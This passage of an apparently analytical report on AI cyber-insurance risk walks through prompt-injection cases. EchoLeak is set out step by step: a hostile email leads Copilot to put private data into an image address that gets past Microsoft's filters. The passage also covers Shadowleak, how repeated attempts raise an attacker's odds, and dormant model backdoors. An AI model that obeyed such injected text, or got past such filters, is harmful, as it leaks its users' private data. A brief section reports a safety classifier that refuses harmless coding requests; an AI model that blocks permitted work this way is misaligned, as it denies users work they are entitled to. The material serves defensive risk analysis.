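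LiteLLM said its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the resulting malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The official container image, which had been safe in March, carried the malware this time. PyPI blocked the release after 1 hour and 43 minutes, and LiteLLM removed the container images about an hour later.

The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

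LiteLLM is much smaller than the leading model providers, which presumably guard their weights more closely than it guarded its releases. But the attack shows how someone could tamper with a provider's model without breaking its cryptography. The attacker would need to impersonate employees who can approve a new version, and the provider's own systems would then release the altered model.

### How many attacks changed a model

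| Incident | What the attackers changed or reached | Did a trusted model change? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, December 2022 | A component of a library for building models | No known change |
| Hugging Face, more than 100 malicious models by 2024 | Model files that the attackers uploaded themselves | No; the danger was code in the files |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Two versions of a library that connects applications to models | No known change; the code stole credentials |
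| Mistral AI's Python package, May 2026 | The software customers use to call its models | No known change |
| Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Business systems and some customer details | No; Anthropic says the weights were not exposed |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A signed release and its container images | No known change; the code stole credentials |

None of these six incidents is known to have corrupted the weights or training data of a model that people already relied on. Four hit libraries, one hit a provider's business systems, and in the sixth the attackers uploaded their own models. There have been other incidents, so these six can't be used to estimate a rate, but they show where attackers have succeeded. Attackers can corrupt the software around a model with one stolen token, and they have done it to the same tool twice in a year.

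Backdoors are harder to notice than some other attacks, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that models are safe. Stolen passwords tend to leave traces, such as strange logins and large bills, and the March malware crashed the machines it infected. A backdoor gives no sign until someone uses the trigger, and even then the victim may take the result for an ordinary mistake.

Attackers also have reasons to leave models alone for now. A stolen cloud key is useful within hours, whereas someone who poisons web pages may have to wait months for a provider to train on them and release the model, with no assurance that the backdoor will work. A criminal gang would probably prefer the key, but an intelligence service might be willing to wait, so the habits of gangs like TeamPCP are weak evidence of what a government would try.

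### What would settle how feasible it is

The most useful experiment would be a larger version of the one by Souly and colleagues. Researchers would pass poisoned documents through ordinary data filters, train a model closer in size to the leading ones on what remains, and then give it the full course of later training. They would choose a backdoor that an attacker would want, such as one that makes an agent send a payment to the wrong account. If a few hundred documents were still enough, an outsider who can publish a website could be a threat to a provider. If later training removed the backdoor, or the attack needed hundreds of thousands of documents, the danger would come mainly from insiders and intruders who gain the same access.

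Better detection would help show whether anyone has already corrupted a model before release. To test detection methods, one team could plant backdoors in some models and leave others clean, and a second team could try to identify the backdoored models without knowing the triggers. Insurers would need to know the success rate, because a weak detector offers little reassurance. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and a test finds half of the backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes would still have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing a backdoor.

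Provenance records, which document where a file came from and who made it, help more with software than with models. PyPI now lets projects publish a signed record with each release, so users can see when a release didn't come through the project's usual process. Such a record could have exposed the March versions, which the attackers uploaded directly, but not the October version, which came through LiteLLM's own process.

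After the March attack, LiteLLM compared each version it had published from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the matching source code and found them all clean. A provider can't check a large model this way, because training it again would be extremely expensive and usually wouldn't produce the same weights. The provider could still record which data went into each version, who supplied it and who approved each stage of training. If a data supplier later reported a breach, the provider would at least know which models to examine.

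Waiting before installing a new release also works well for libraries. PyPI advises developers to set their software to ignore any package less than, for example, three days old. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for less than three hours, so this setting would have kept them out. A three-day wait would do little against a backdoored model, since nobody is likely to find the backdoor in that time.

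The providers hold the remaining evidence. They know whether their filters have caught planted documents, whether anyone has entered the systems that store weights, and whether a stored model has ever failed a hash check. When Anthropic said that intruders had not reached its weights, its customers had to rely on that statement. Jensen and Wang, by contrast, named the exposed key, the date of its first use and the approval rule that their company had relaxed, so outsiders could see what had gone wrong. Providers could publish similar reports on attempts against their training data and weights, including failed attempts, and let an outside auditor check the logs.

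## Whether connecting a model to company systems opens attacks that ordinary controls miss

An attacker who can't alter the furniture retailer's model or its libraries can still email instructions to the assistant. A virus scanner won't stop this, because the email contains only text and the assistant has permission to read it. Connecting the model to a mailbox and a database also creates more access tokens to steal and more software to patch, but companies have dealt with those problems for years. Whether ordinary controls miss an attack depends largely on whether the attacker manipulates the model or exploits the tokens and software that connect it to other systems.

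### One input for instructions and data

When a shop's website asks its database for a customer's orders, it can send the command and the customer's name separately. If someone has registered under a name that looks like a command, the database still treats it as a name. Programmers adopted this method after years of attacks on websites, and it works because a database has strict rules about what counts as a command.

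A language model receives instructions and emails in one sequence of tokens, with no separate place for commands. Markers show where each part begins, and providers train models to give the retailer's instructions more weight than an email. But the model has only learned this preference from examples, and no rule in the software enforces it, so an attacker can look for wording that the training didn't prepare the model to resist. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that the usual remedy for databases, checking that an input fits a fixed format, doesn't work for ordinary language.

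The retailer can't tell the model to ignore every request in an email, either. A customer may write, "Please deliver the sofa to my sister's house instead," and the assistant is there to help with that. It should refuse if the same email asks for other customers' addresses. Both are polite requests in plain English, and they differ only in whether the customer has a right to make them. The model has to infer this from text that the attacker partly wrote.

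At-Bay (2026), an insurer that also sells security monitoring, compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a fraudster talks an employee into breaking the rules. Technical controls can miss prompt injection because an attacker who tricks an assistant into misusing its access doesn't need to steal its token, just as a fraudster who persuades a clerk to read out a customer's address doesn't need the clerk's password.

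### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A hijacked model with little access can do little harm. An assistant that only summarises public web pages, for example, might produce a bad summary. The risk of theft grows as the owner connects it to more systems. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

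The retailer's assistant has all three if it can send its own replies. Removing any one of them blocks this route to stealing data:

- **No private data.** If the assistant can read only the delivery policy on the public website, an attacker can hijack it but will find nothing secret to take.
- **No untrusted text.** If it works only from documents that trusted staff wrote, an outsider has nowhere to put the instructions.
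- **No way out.** If nothing the assistant produces can leave the company, it may follow the attacker's instructions and collect a thousand addresses, but the attacker never receives them.

In practice each is hard to remove completely. A customer service assistant has to read what customers write, and its replies go back to those customers, any of whom may be an attacker. Data can also leave in less obvious ways. A web search sends the search terms to another company's server, and loading a picture sends the picture's address to whoever hosts it. Untrusted text can also come from inside the company, for example when an employee saves a supplier's brochure in a shared folder.

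An assistant that can't communicate outside the company could still sabotage it by deleting orders or putting the wrong bank details in a document that staff rely on. The "rule of two" that Trout and colleagues recommend to underwriters accounts for this by counting important changes inside the company as well as external communication.

Leung and colleagues conclude that firms should address the three-part condition with controls before insurance. They treat it as a design flaw that a system's owner can fix, unlike many firms' dependence on one model, which no single owner can change. They also call the condition a "deterministic" root of the problem, which is a little strong. When all three parts are present, theft is possible, but the attacker still has to find wording that works.

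### EchoLeak as a flow of data

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat messages. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. The flaw, called EchoLeak, has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction shows how the data would have travelled:

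1. An outsider's email, worded like ordinary business correspondence, reaches an employee's mailbox. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions doesn't recognise it as an attack.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email. It selects sensitive details from the material it has retrieved and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. Another safeguard, which removes outside links, misses this one.
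4. The employee's screen tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, but a Microsoft service on the approved list passes the request on.
5. The attacker's server records the address that it received, and the stolen details are in that address.

The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen nothing odd, except perhaps an image that failed to load. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a security team might have thought it had no way to send data outside the company. The attack involved no malware or strange login, and Copilot read only files that the employee was entitled to read. A control that checks whether a user may open a file would have correctly allowed each one.

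Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. The company said nobody had exploited it against customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This is Microsoft's own account, but the company was well placed to check because the last stage of the attack ran through one of its services. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial service, though the extraction was a demonstration by researchers. Willison instead describes the flaw as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

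Microsoft gave EchoLeak an official severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Such scores describe how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much harm could follow. They don't measure how often attackers try, which an insurer would also need to know.

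The same paper describes Shadowleak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A researcher sent an email containing instructions that a human reader wouldn't see. When the tool searched the inbox, it could collect private details and send them to an outside web page. The request to that page came from OpenAI's servers, where Deep Research runs, so the employer's own monitoring might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after learning of it, and there is no public evidence of victims.

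### A small chance, repeated

Providers can train a model to resist hostile text, and deployers can add filters. If an attack then works only once in a hundred attempts, that may sound safe. But anyone can send the retailer a hundred emails. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, a single attempt fails with probability 0.99. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 10% with ten attempts and more than 99% with 500. If better training cuts *p* to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%.

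The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. If a model resists a particular wording almost every time, sending the same email again adds little, and 100 attempts may be equivalent to only a few independent ones. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests. The attacker could also rent the same model and practise on it privately, so the retailer might see only the attempt that works. EchoLeak also depended on Copilot retrieving the email. Aim Security noted that an attacker could improve the odds by covering more subjects that employees were likely to ask about.

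A published success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. It also depends on what the testers let the model do. Standard tests include AgentDojo, for agents that use tools, and WASP, for agents that browse the web. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests attacks on agents connected to business software that companies rent online, which is closer to the retailer's situation. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. To compare two defended models, an insurer would want both to face the same attackers, with the same connectors and number of attempts. It would also want the attackers to know which defences they faced, since a filter that stops last year's attacks may not stop someone who has studied it.

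The success rate should also reflect what the attacker achieved. If a model obeys a hostile email but its connector won't release the data, the retailer has lost nothing, even though the model has failed one kind of test.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, thieves took data from hundreds of companies that had connected a chatbot to their customer records, without needing to send the chatbot any messages. The chatbot, Drift, is owned by the sales software company Salesloft and chats with visitors to company websites. Many companies had connected it to the customer records they keep in Salesforce, and each connection depended on an access token.

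Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store program code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' software. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that they used the tokens to export large volumes of Salesforce data from at least 8 to 18 August.

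To get into more systems, the attackers also searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for the data storage company Snowflake, according to Help Net Security's *Hundreds of Salesforce customer orgs hit in clever attack*. Employees sometimes paste these credentials into customer records, for example when helping someone with a technical problem. So a company that cancelled its Drift token could still have to replace every password that had ever appeared in its Salesforce account.

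Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number of victims is probably between the two, since some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have disclosed it.

This was a credential failure. Salesforce received valid tokens and returned the data those tokens gave access to. The theft would have worked the same way if Drift had been an online calendar. Because the thieves never used the chatbot, keeping untrusted text out of it would not have stopped them, and prompt injection testing would not have found the problem.

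Ordinary controls were relevant here, but customers did not control many of them. The security company SpecterOps explains in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that Salesloft held the tokens. Each customer's Salesforce data was therefore only as safe as Salesloft's cloud, although most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app. Even a customer that required its staff to use two-step login could have lost its data, because a token works without a login. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft left important questions unanswered, including how the thieves got into its GitHub account and why it kept the tokens where it did.

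AI still contributed to the exposure, because companies gave Drift access to their records so that it could work. Each new assistant tends to need several such tokens, and the retailer may not know where each vendor stores them.

### Ransomware through Langflow, and other losses

The JadePuffer ransomware attack of July 2026 also bypassed the victim's model. The attacker entered through Langflow, which connects models to data sources and other tools. At-Bay describes what appears to be the same attack and says the attacker's AI agent carried out the technical stages on its own. But At-Bay cites a news article whose headline says the attack "still needed a human".

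The attacker in this case used AI as a tool and also got in through AI software. Neither step involved prompt injection, and installing the fix for Langflow's known flaw would have blocked that route. Software like this is an attractive target because it needs credentials for everything it connects. A company can also overlook it, because a developer might set it up to try an idea and leave it running, and the security team can't patch a program it doesn't know about. Only 38% of the companies in IBM's 2026 breach survey required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

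At-Bay has seen several insurance claims for a more mundane loss. Thieves stole a policyholder's key to OpenAI's models and ran large numbers of requests at the policyholder's expense. One victim's monthly bill rose to nearly six figures. This too is credential theft, and a spending limit on the key would have capped the cost.

At-Bay reports that attackers have also used Meta's AI assistant to hijack well-known Instagram accounts, including some tied to the Obama White House, and classes this as prompt injection. According to the article it cites, the hackers "simply asked" for access, so the problem may have been less hidden instructions than an assistant that could hand over an account without properly checking who was asking. Either way, the attackers didn't have to break into Meta's systems, because the assistant had the authority to help people recover accounts and they got it to use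 that authority for them.

### What each control can stop

These cases involve different weaknesses, so no single control deals with all of them. The entries below are based on how each attack works, and how much each control helps would depend on how well a company set it up.

| Control | Hostile email to an assistant | Stolen connector token | Known flaw in AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the assistant can reveal or change | Limits what the thief can export | Limits where the intruder can go next |
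| Separating untrusted text | Can block the attack if software enforces it | No effect | No effect |
| Human approval | Stops harmful actions that a person recognises | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Little effect while the assistant is working | Can shorten or prevent the theft | Makes stolen keys less useful |
| Logging | Helps if it records what the model read and sent | Can reveal unusual exports | Can reveal the intrusion |
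| Prompt patching | Helps only with flaws in the surrounding software | No effect on a valid token | Prevents entry |

Least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access it needs, is the most widely useful of these. Suppose the retailer has 40,000 customers. If the assistant's token gives access to every record, one successful email could expose them all. The same attack exposes only one record if the connector returns only the one that matches the sender's email address. The attacker could forge another customer's address, but the reply would then go to that customer. The connector has to enforce this check, because writing "look up nobody but the sender" in the assistant's instructions relies on the model to resist the attack.

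Separating untrusted text can mean marking it or keeping it away from the model that has access to company data. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text as material the model should not take instructions from. This is easy to do and may help, but it still depends on the model following the marks. A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the customer's email and can only fill in a form with an eight-digit order number and one of ten kinds of request. The second has access to the database but sees only the form. An attacker may still get the first model to choose the wrong kind of request, but can't pass written instructions to the second. The system is less useful to the retailer, since some customers have problems that don't fit the form. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option that keeps outside email away from Copilot in some settings, with a similar loss of usefulness.

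Filters are weaker than this kind of separation because they have to recognise an attack, and the same request can be phrased or encoded in many ways. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter. Leung and colleagues mention two free collections of such safeguards, LlamaFirewall and OpenGuardrails, whose developers call them experimental. Filters are still worth having because they make each attempt less likely to work.

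Human approval works best when it is limited to a few important actions. An employee who must phone the supplier to confirm every change of bank details could stop a fraud that began with a hijacked assistant. The same employee approving 300 routine replies a day will probably start to skim them. Approval can also come too late. In EchoLeak, the data would have left when the answer appeared on the screen, before an employee could read and reject it.

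Companies often drop this check because they want the assistant to act quickly. At-Bay describes a 2026 fraud in which criminals sent retailers AI-made pictures of damaged goods and collected instant refunds, taking $800,000 before anyone caught them. The refund system worked as designed but was given false evidence, so no model was hijacked. The remedy for a hijacked model would be much the same, though. If the furniture retailer lets its assistant issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, and no more than 20 a day, an attacker can take at most $1,000 a day. The limit doesn't make an attack less likely, but it makes the cost predictable, and an insurer can check the limit without understanding the model.

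Access tokens can have limits too. A token might allow reading but not exporting, work only from the vendor's own network addresses, or expire after an hour. Expiry helps only if the thief can't steal the longer-lived credential the vendor uses to get a new token. Google advised Drift's customers to cancel and replace the credentials for every application connected to Drift. To do that quickly, a company needs a list of its connectors and what each one can reach.

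Logging can't undo a theft, but it may help the retailer stop an attacker before an attempt works. In the earlier example, 100 attempts with a 1% chance each gave the attacker a 63% chance overall. If the retailer notices 1 in 20 failed attempts and permanently blocks the attacker the first time, the chance falls to about 17%. The attacker could return under a new name, so the real benefit would be smaller. The retailer also needs records of what the assistant did with a hostile email, because its mail server would show only that the email arrived. Shadowleak shows why some of the necessary logs have to come from the provider.

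Someone also has to act on the logs. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations have not rehearsed their response to an AI incident. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. A team that knows how to disconnect a stolen laptop may not know how to cut an assistant off from the customer database without stopping all customer service. A rehearsal could reveal that gap before an attack.

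### Two figures of 92%

Erin Kenneally, who advises insurers on AI, says that standard cyber controls wouldn't have helped in about 92% of AI incidents. If the same were true of attacks on connected models, most of the controls insurers now ask customers to have would do little to stop those attacks.

The figure comes from 357 publicly reported incidents between about April 2025 and March 2026, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally took them from sources such as the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. She judged whether a standard control, put in place beforehand, could plausibly have interrupted or greatly reduced the harm in each incident. She found no such control for 329 incidents, or 92.2%. In the other 28, standard controls would have helped but not prevented the harm entirely.

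Many of the 357 incidents weren't attacks. Kenneally's examples include bias, harmful advice and a legal citation that a model made up. Standard controls such as two-step login weren't defeated in these incidents, because nobody had designed them to prevent such problems. Kenneally similarly says that these controls can't establish whether a decision by an authorised AI system is "accurate, appropriate or within authority". The question of authority does apply to a hijacked assistant, which uses real permissions for something its owner never approved.

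For model compromise, the useful figure would be the share of attacks in which standard controls wouldn't have helped. The 92% is compatible with almost any share. If 300 of the 357 incidents had no attacker and no suitable control, controls would have been no help in 29 of the 57 attacks, or about half. If all 329 incidents without a suitable control were mistakes, controls would have helped at least partly in every attack.

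The sample is also skewed towards events that reach the news, because it comes from public databases. A chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to be reported than a stolen token. Deciding whether a control would have helped also takes judgement, and Kenneally had already argued in her April 2025 paper *Artificial Insurance*, before most of these incidents took place, that existing controls and insurance don't fit AI. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell insurers the evidence that she says they lack. She may still be right, but it would help if someone with no commercial interest in the result repeated the exercise.

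IBM's latest survey of data breaches suggests instead that access controls were often missing. The Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, according to IBM (2026), which paid for the work and sells security products. Security Management reports that 92% of the organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. A year earlier, the corresponding figures in IBM (2025) were 13% and 97%.

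The most common causes of the AI breaches were also familiar. Compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud systems each accounted for 27%. Both causes resemble the Drift and Langflow cases more than EchoLeak.

Kenneally and IBM can both be right because they counted different things. Kenneally started from publicly known harms of every kind, while IBM started from companies that knew somebody had broken in. Prompt injection could easily be missing from both, because a reporter may never learn of it and a company that finds no intruder may not realise it had a breach.

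IBM's survey doesn't prove that access controls would have prevented the breaches, since only 40% of all the companies used any access controls on AI models and data. The published figures imply that about 4% of the companies with controls had an AI breach, compared with about 31% of those without. This gap is probably exaggerated, because IBM asked about "proper" controls in one place and any controls in the other, and a company that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls weren't proper. Every company in the sample had also suffered a breach of some kind, so the survey can't show how many companies with good controls had none.

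## Whether one compromise would spread across firms and sectors

The furniture retailer can limit what its assistant can access, but it can't control how many other companies use the same model. If someone corrupted that model, an insurer's losses would depend on how many of its policyholders used it, what they let it do and how soon they stopped using it. Published figures give a rough idea of how many firms share a provider, but much less information about what those firms let the models do or how quickly they could switch.

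### What the 80% figure measures

Trout and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. They cite *2025*, the yearly market report of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which puts the three companies' combined share at 88%.

The 88% is a share of spending, not of deployments. In November 2025 Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers whose companies already used AI and asked what share of their AI work went to each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the results with published accounts. A bank that sends a model a million requests a day therefore counts for far more than a retailer that sends a thousand. A company that runs a free model on its own machines pays no provider, so the figure probably understates how common these deployments are.

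Investors also disagree about which provider is largest. Tully and colleagues give Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) gives OpenAI about 56% of spending at 100 large companies. Tully's firm, Menlo, has invested in Anthropic, and Wang's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. Both estimates could still be right, because Wang, Kahl and Xu left out startups that sell AI coding tools, and Anthropic is strongest in coding.

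The same three companies' combined share of spending rose from 69% in 2023 to 88% by the end of 2025, on Menlo's figures. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put it at 77% by July 2025. But the largest single share fell from OpenAI's 50% in 2023 to Anthropic's 40% at the end of 2025. By another measure, concentration hardly changed. The chance that two randomly chosen dollars of spending both went to the same one of the three companies was about 27% in 2023 and 28% in 2025. For an insurer worried about one corrupted model, the largest single share matters more than the three companies' combined share, unless an attack works on all three.

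An insurer also needs to know how many of the firms it covers use each provider. Wang and colleagues found that 78% of the large companies they studied had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, so at least 22% had both. A compromise at OpenAI could affect about 780 of 1,000 policyholders like these. The number would be much lower among ordinary firms. At the rate the ONS found in Britain, only about 180 of 1,000 firms with 10 or more staff would use language models from any provider.

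The figures for cloud computing need similar care because they are shares of all cloud spending, most of which may have nothing to do with AI agents. Trout and colleagues give the three largest companies a share of roughly 60%. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) supports this, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16% in the third quarter of 2026, or 61% in total. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the total was 61% in 2023 and 63% in the third quarter of 2025, so it has barely changed. Anthropic now appears in the cloud rankings too, with 2%.

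### Company, model version, cloud and connector

Two firms that both use Claude can share few dependencies if one calls an old version through Amazon and the other calls a new version directly. A firm can depend on at least four things, each of which fails differently.

| What the firm depends on | What could go wrong | What would keep the firm working |
|---|---|---|
| The provider as a company | Bankruptcy, a general outage, or an intruder in the release system | A model from another provider |
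| One model version | Withdrawal, retirement or a corrupted update | Another version, possibly from the same provider |
| One cloud | A regional outage | The same model through a different cloud |
| One connector | Stolen tokens or a software flaw | Staff who log in to the other system directly |

Protection against one of these failures may be useless against another. A firm that can reach the same model through two clouds will survive an outage at one of them, but if the model is corrupted, both clouds will deliver the corrupted version. The companies that lost data through Drift shared a connector, and which model they used made no difference.

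Two providers can also share a supplier that their customers have not considered. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, interrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. A firm that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both for several hours.

Dependence on a model version is easy to overlook because the provider is still in business and its other models still work. On 15 June 2026 Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Software that requested either model by name then got an error and was not automatically switched to a newer model, according to Claude Marketplaces (2026). Requesting a fixed version does keep the model from changing until the deployer chooses to change it. A deployer that always uses the newest version avoids errors from retired models but receives a bad update as soon as the provider releases it.

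Many firms would struggle to fill in the table for themselves. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI uses ready-made, up from 53% a year earlier. The vendor then usually chooses the model and the cloud, and often the connectors, and can change them without the customer noticing.

### How one shared event changes a portfolio

In the earlier example of shared dependence, one compromise hit all 1,000 retailers. In a second invented example, a compromise hits only a fifth of the policyholders. An insurer has 1,000 policies, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 10 claims a year, or $10 million. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, which is about 3.1 claims, or $3.1 million. The one-in-200-year loss is about $19 million.

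Now suppose part of the risk comes from a shared provider. Each firm has a 0.8% chance of a loss of its own, which gives 8 expected claims. There is also a 1% chance each year of an event at the provider that hits 200 firms, which adds another 2. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the variance now has two parts:

variance = 1,000 × 0.008 × 0.992 + 200² × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 8 + 396

The standard deviation rises to about $20 million (the square root of 404). Almost all of it comes from an event that accounts for only a fifth of the expected loss.

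| | Independent losses | With a shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10m | $10m |
| Standard deviation | $3m | $20m |
| One-in-50-year loss | $17m | $15m |
| One-in-200-year loss | $19m | $208m |

The one-in-200-year loss is now about $208 million, because a provider event happens in one year out of 100 and losses reach at least that amount in half of those years. The one-in-50-year loss, however, has fallen. In the 99 years out of 100 without a provider event, the portfolio with the shared provider has slightly fewer claims than the safer one, so an insurer that looked only at recent results might think it had become better at choosing customers.

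The correlation between any two firms' losses in this example is only about 0.04, which an analyst could easily mistake for noise. But if the event hits a fifth of the portfolio whenever it occurs, this small correlation is enough to keep the standard deviation of the total loss at about twice the expected loss, however many policies the insurer sells.

Both the 200 firms and the $1 million are assumptions. A portfolio of large companies could easily have more than 200 firms that use the same provider, while a portfolio of small builders would probably have far fewer. The $1 million is harder to defend because it assumes every affected firm would lose as much from a shared event as from a serious attack aimed at it alone. If each lost $100,000 instead, the one-in-200-year loss would be about $28 million, which would be manageable for an insurer that already had to prepare for $19 million.

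### CrowdStrike as a measure of scale

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of the disruption a widespread technical failure can cause. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and some companies needed days to recover.

Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because large companies pay the first part of a loss themselves and often have low policy limits. Even the higher figure is only two or three times the $400 million to $500 million that Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb from a single company's malfunctioning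 agent.

This evidence both supports and weakens the view that a shared model could cause a catastrophe. One supplier's mistake stopped work at airlines, hospitals and banks on the same morning, so failures can be widespread and costly even without an attacker. But insurers paid for a small part of the damage, and they could easily afford the total.

A language model outage would probably do less damage than the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, so its failure disabled the whole computer, including programs that had nothing to do with security. If a hosted model stops, the retailer's staff can still open the customer database and write their own replies. But a compromised model that keeps running could do more damage, because staff might use it for two months without realizing anything is wrong, whereas everyone could see that the computers had crashed.

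### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. The US government had learned of a way to get past the model's safeguards and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it. The order arrived at 5.21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few security partners could use.

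The suspension immediately affected users of other companies' products. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it didn't know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it, and promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. A firm that bought the model through a cloud company may therefore have waited longer than one that bought it directly.

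In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, the CyberCube paper that sets out six families of AI losses, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum use the case as their example of a failure in the AI supply chain. They call it the first time the US government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Anthropic's statements support most of this, but the order concerned only foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because it could not tell which users they were. This matters for estimating how such events spread, because a provider that could verify its users might have kept American customers connected.

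Nobody had compromised the model, so the episode is evidence about the effects of losing a model and tells us little about attacks. A provider can lose a leading model within hours, for a reason its customers could not have foreseen. The loss can also be narrow, as it was here, because all of Anthropic's other models kept working. Many customers could presumably return to the model they had used the week before. A model that firms had relied on for a year would have been much harder to replace.

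The model also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A firm that tested Fable 5 on 10 June and resumed work with it on 1 July was using a product with the same name that would refuse some tasks it had previously done. An attacker who altered a model would not announce the change, as Anthropic did.

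### Outages and silent corruption

Customers notice an outage quickly. In June 2025, an update to OpenAI's servers disrupted ChatGPT and the API that other companies' software uses. The disruption lasted much of a day, and customers knew within minutes that something was wrong. Such failures may be fairly common for now. Trout and colleagues say the big cloud companies have proved that they can keep downtime low, but that model providers haven't yet.

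Cyber policies usually cover lost income only after a waiting period, so most short outages at a provider would cost insurers little or nothing. Suppose an outage lasts 10 hours and costs each of 200 retailers $2,000 an hour, for a total of $4 million. If the waiting period is eight hours and the policies cover only losses after it, the insurers owe $800,000.

The loss from silent corruption depends on how many replies the attacker changes. Suppose each retailer's assistant gives the retailer's bank details to 40 customers a day, who each pay $500. If the attacker changes the details in 1 reply in 100, they take an average of $200 a day from each retailer. Over 60 days without detection, that comes to $12,000 from each and $2.4 million from all 200. If the attacker changes every reply, they take $20,000 a day from each retailer. The retailers would quickly notice that no payments were arriving,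 but if that took two days, they would lose $8 million in total.

In this example the obvious theft brings in more than the hidden one, because staying hidden limits how much the attacker can take at a time. A hidden attack therefore doesn't always cost victims more. A worse case is a backdoor that does nothing for a year while more firms adopt the model and become exposed, then acts everywhere on the same day.

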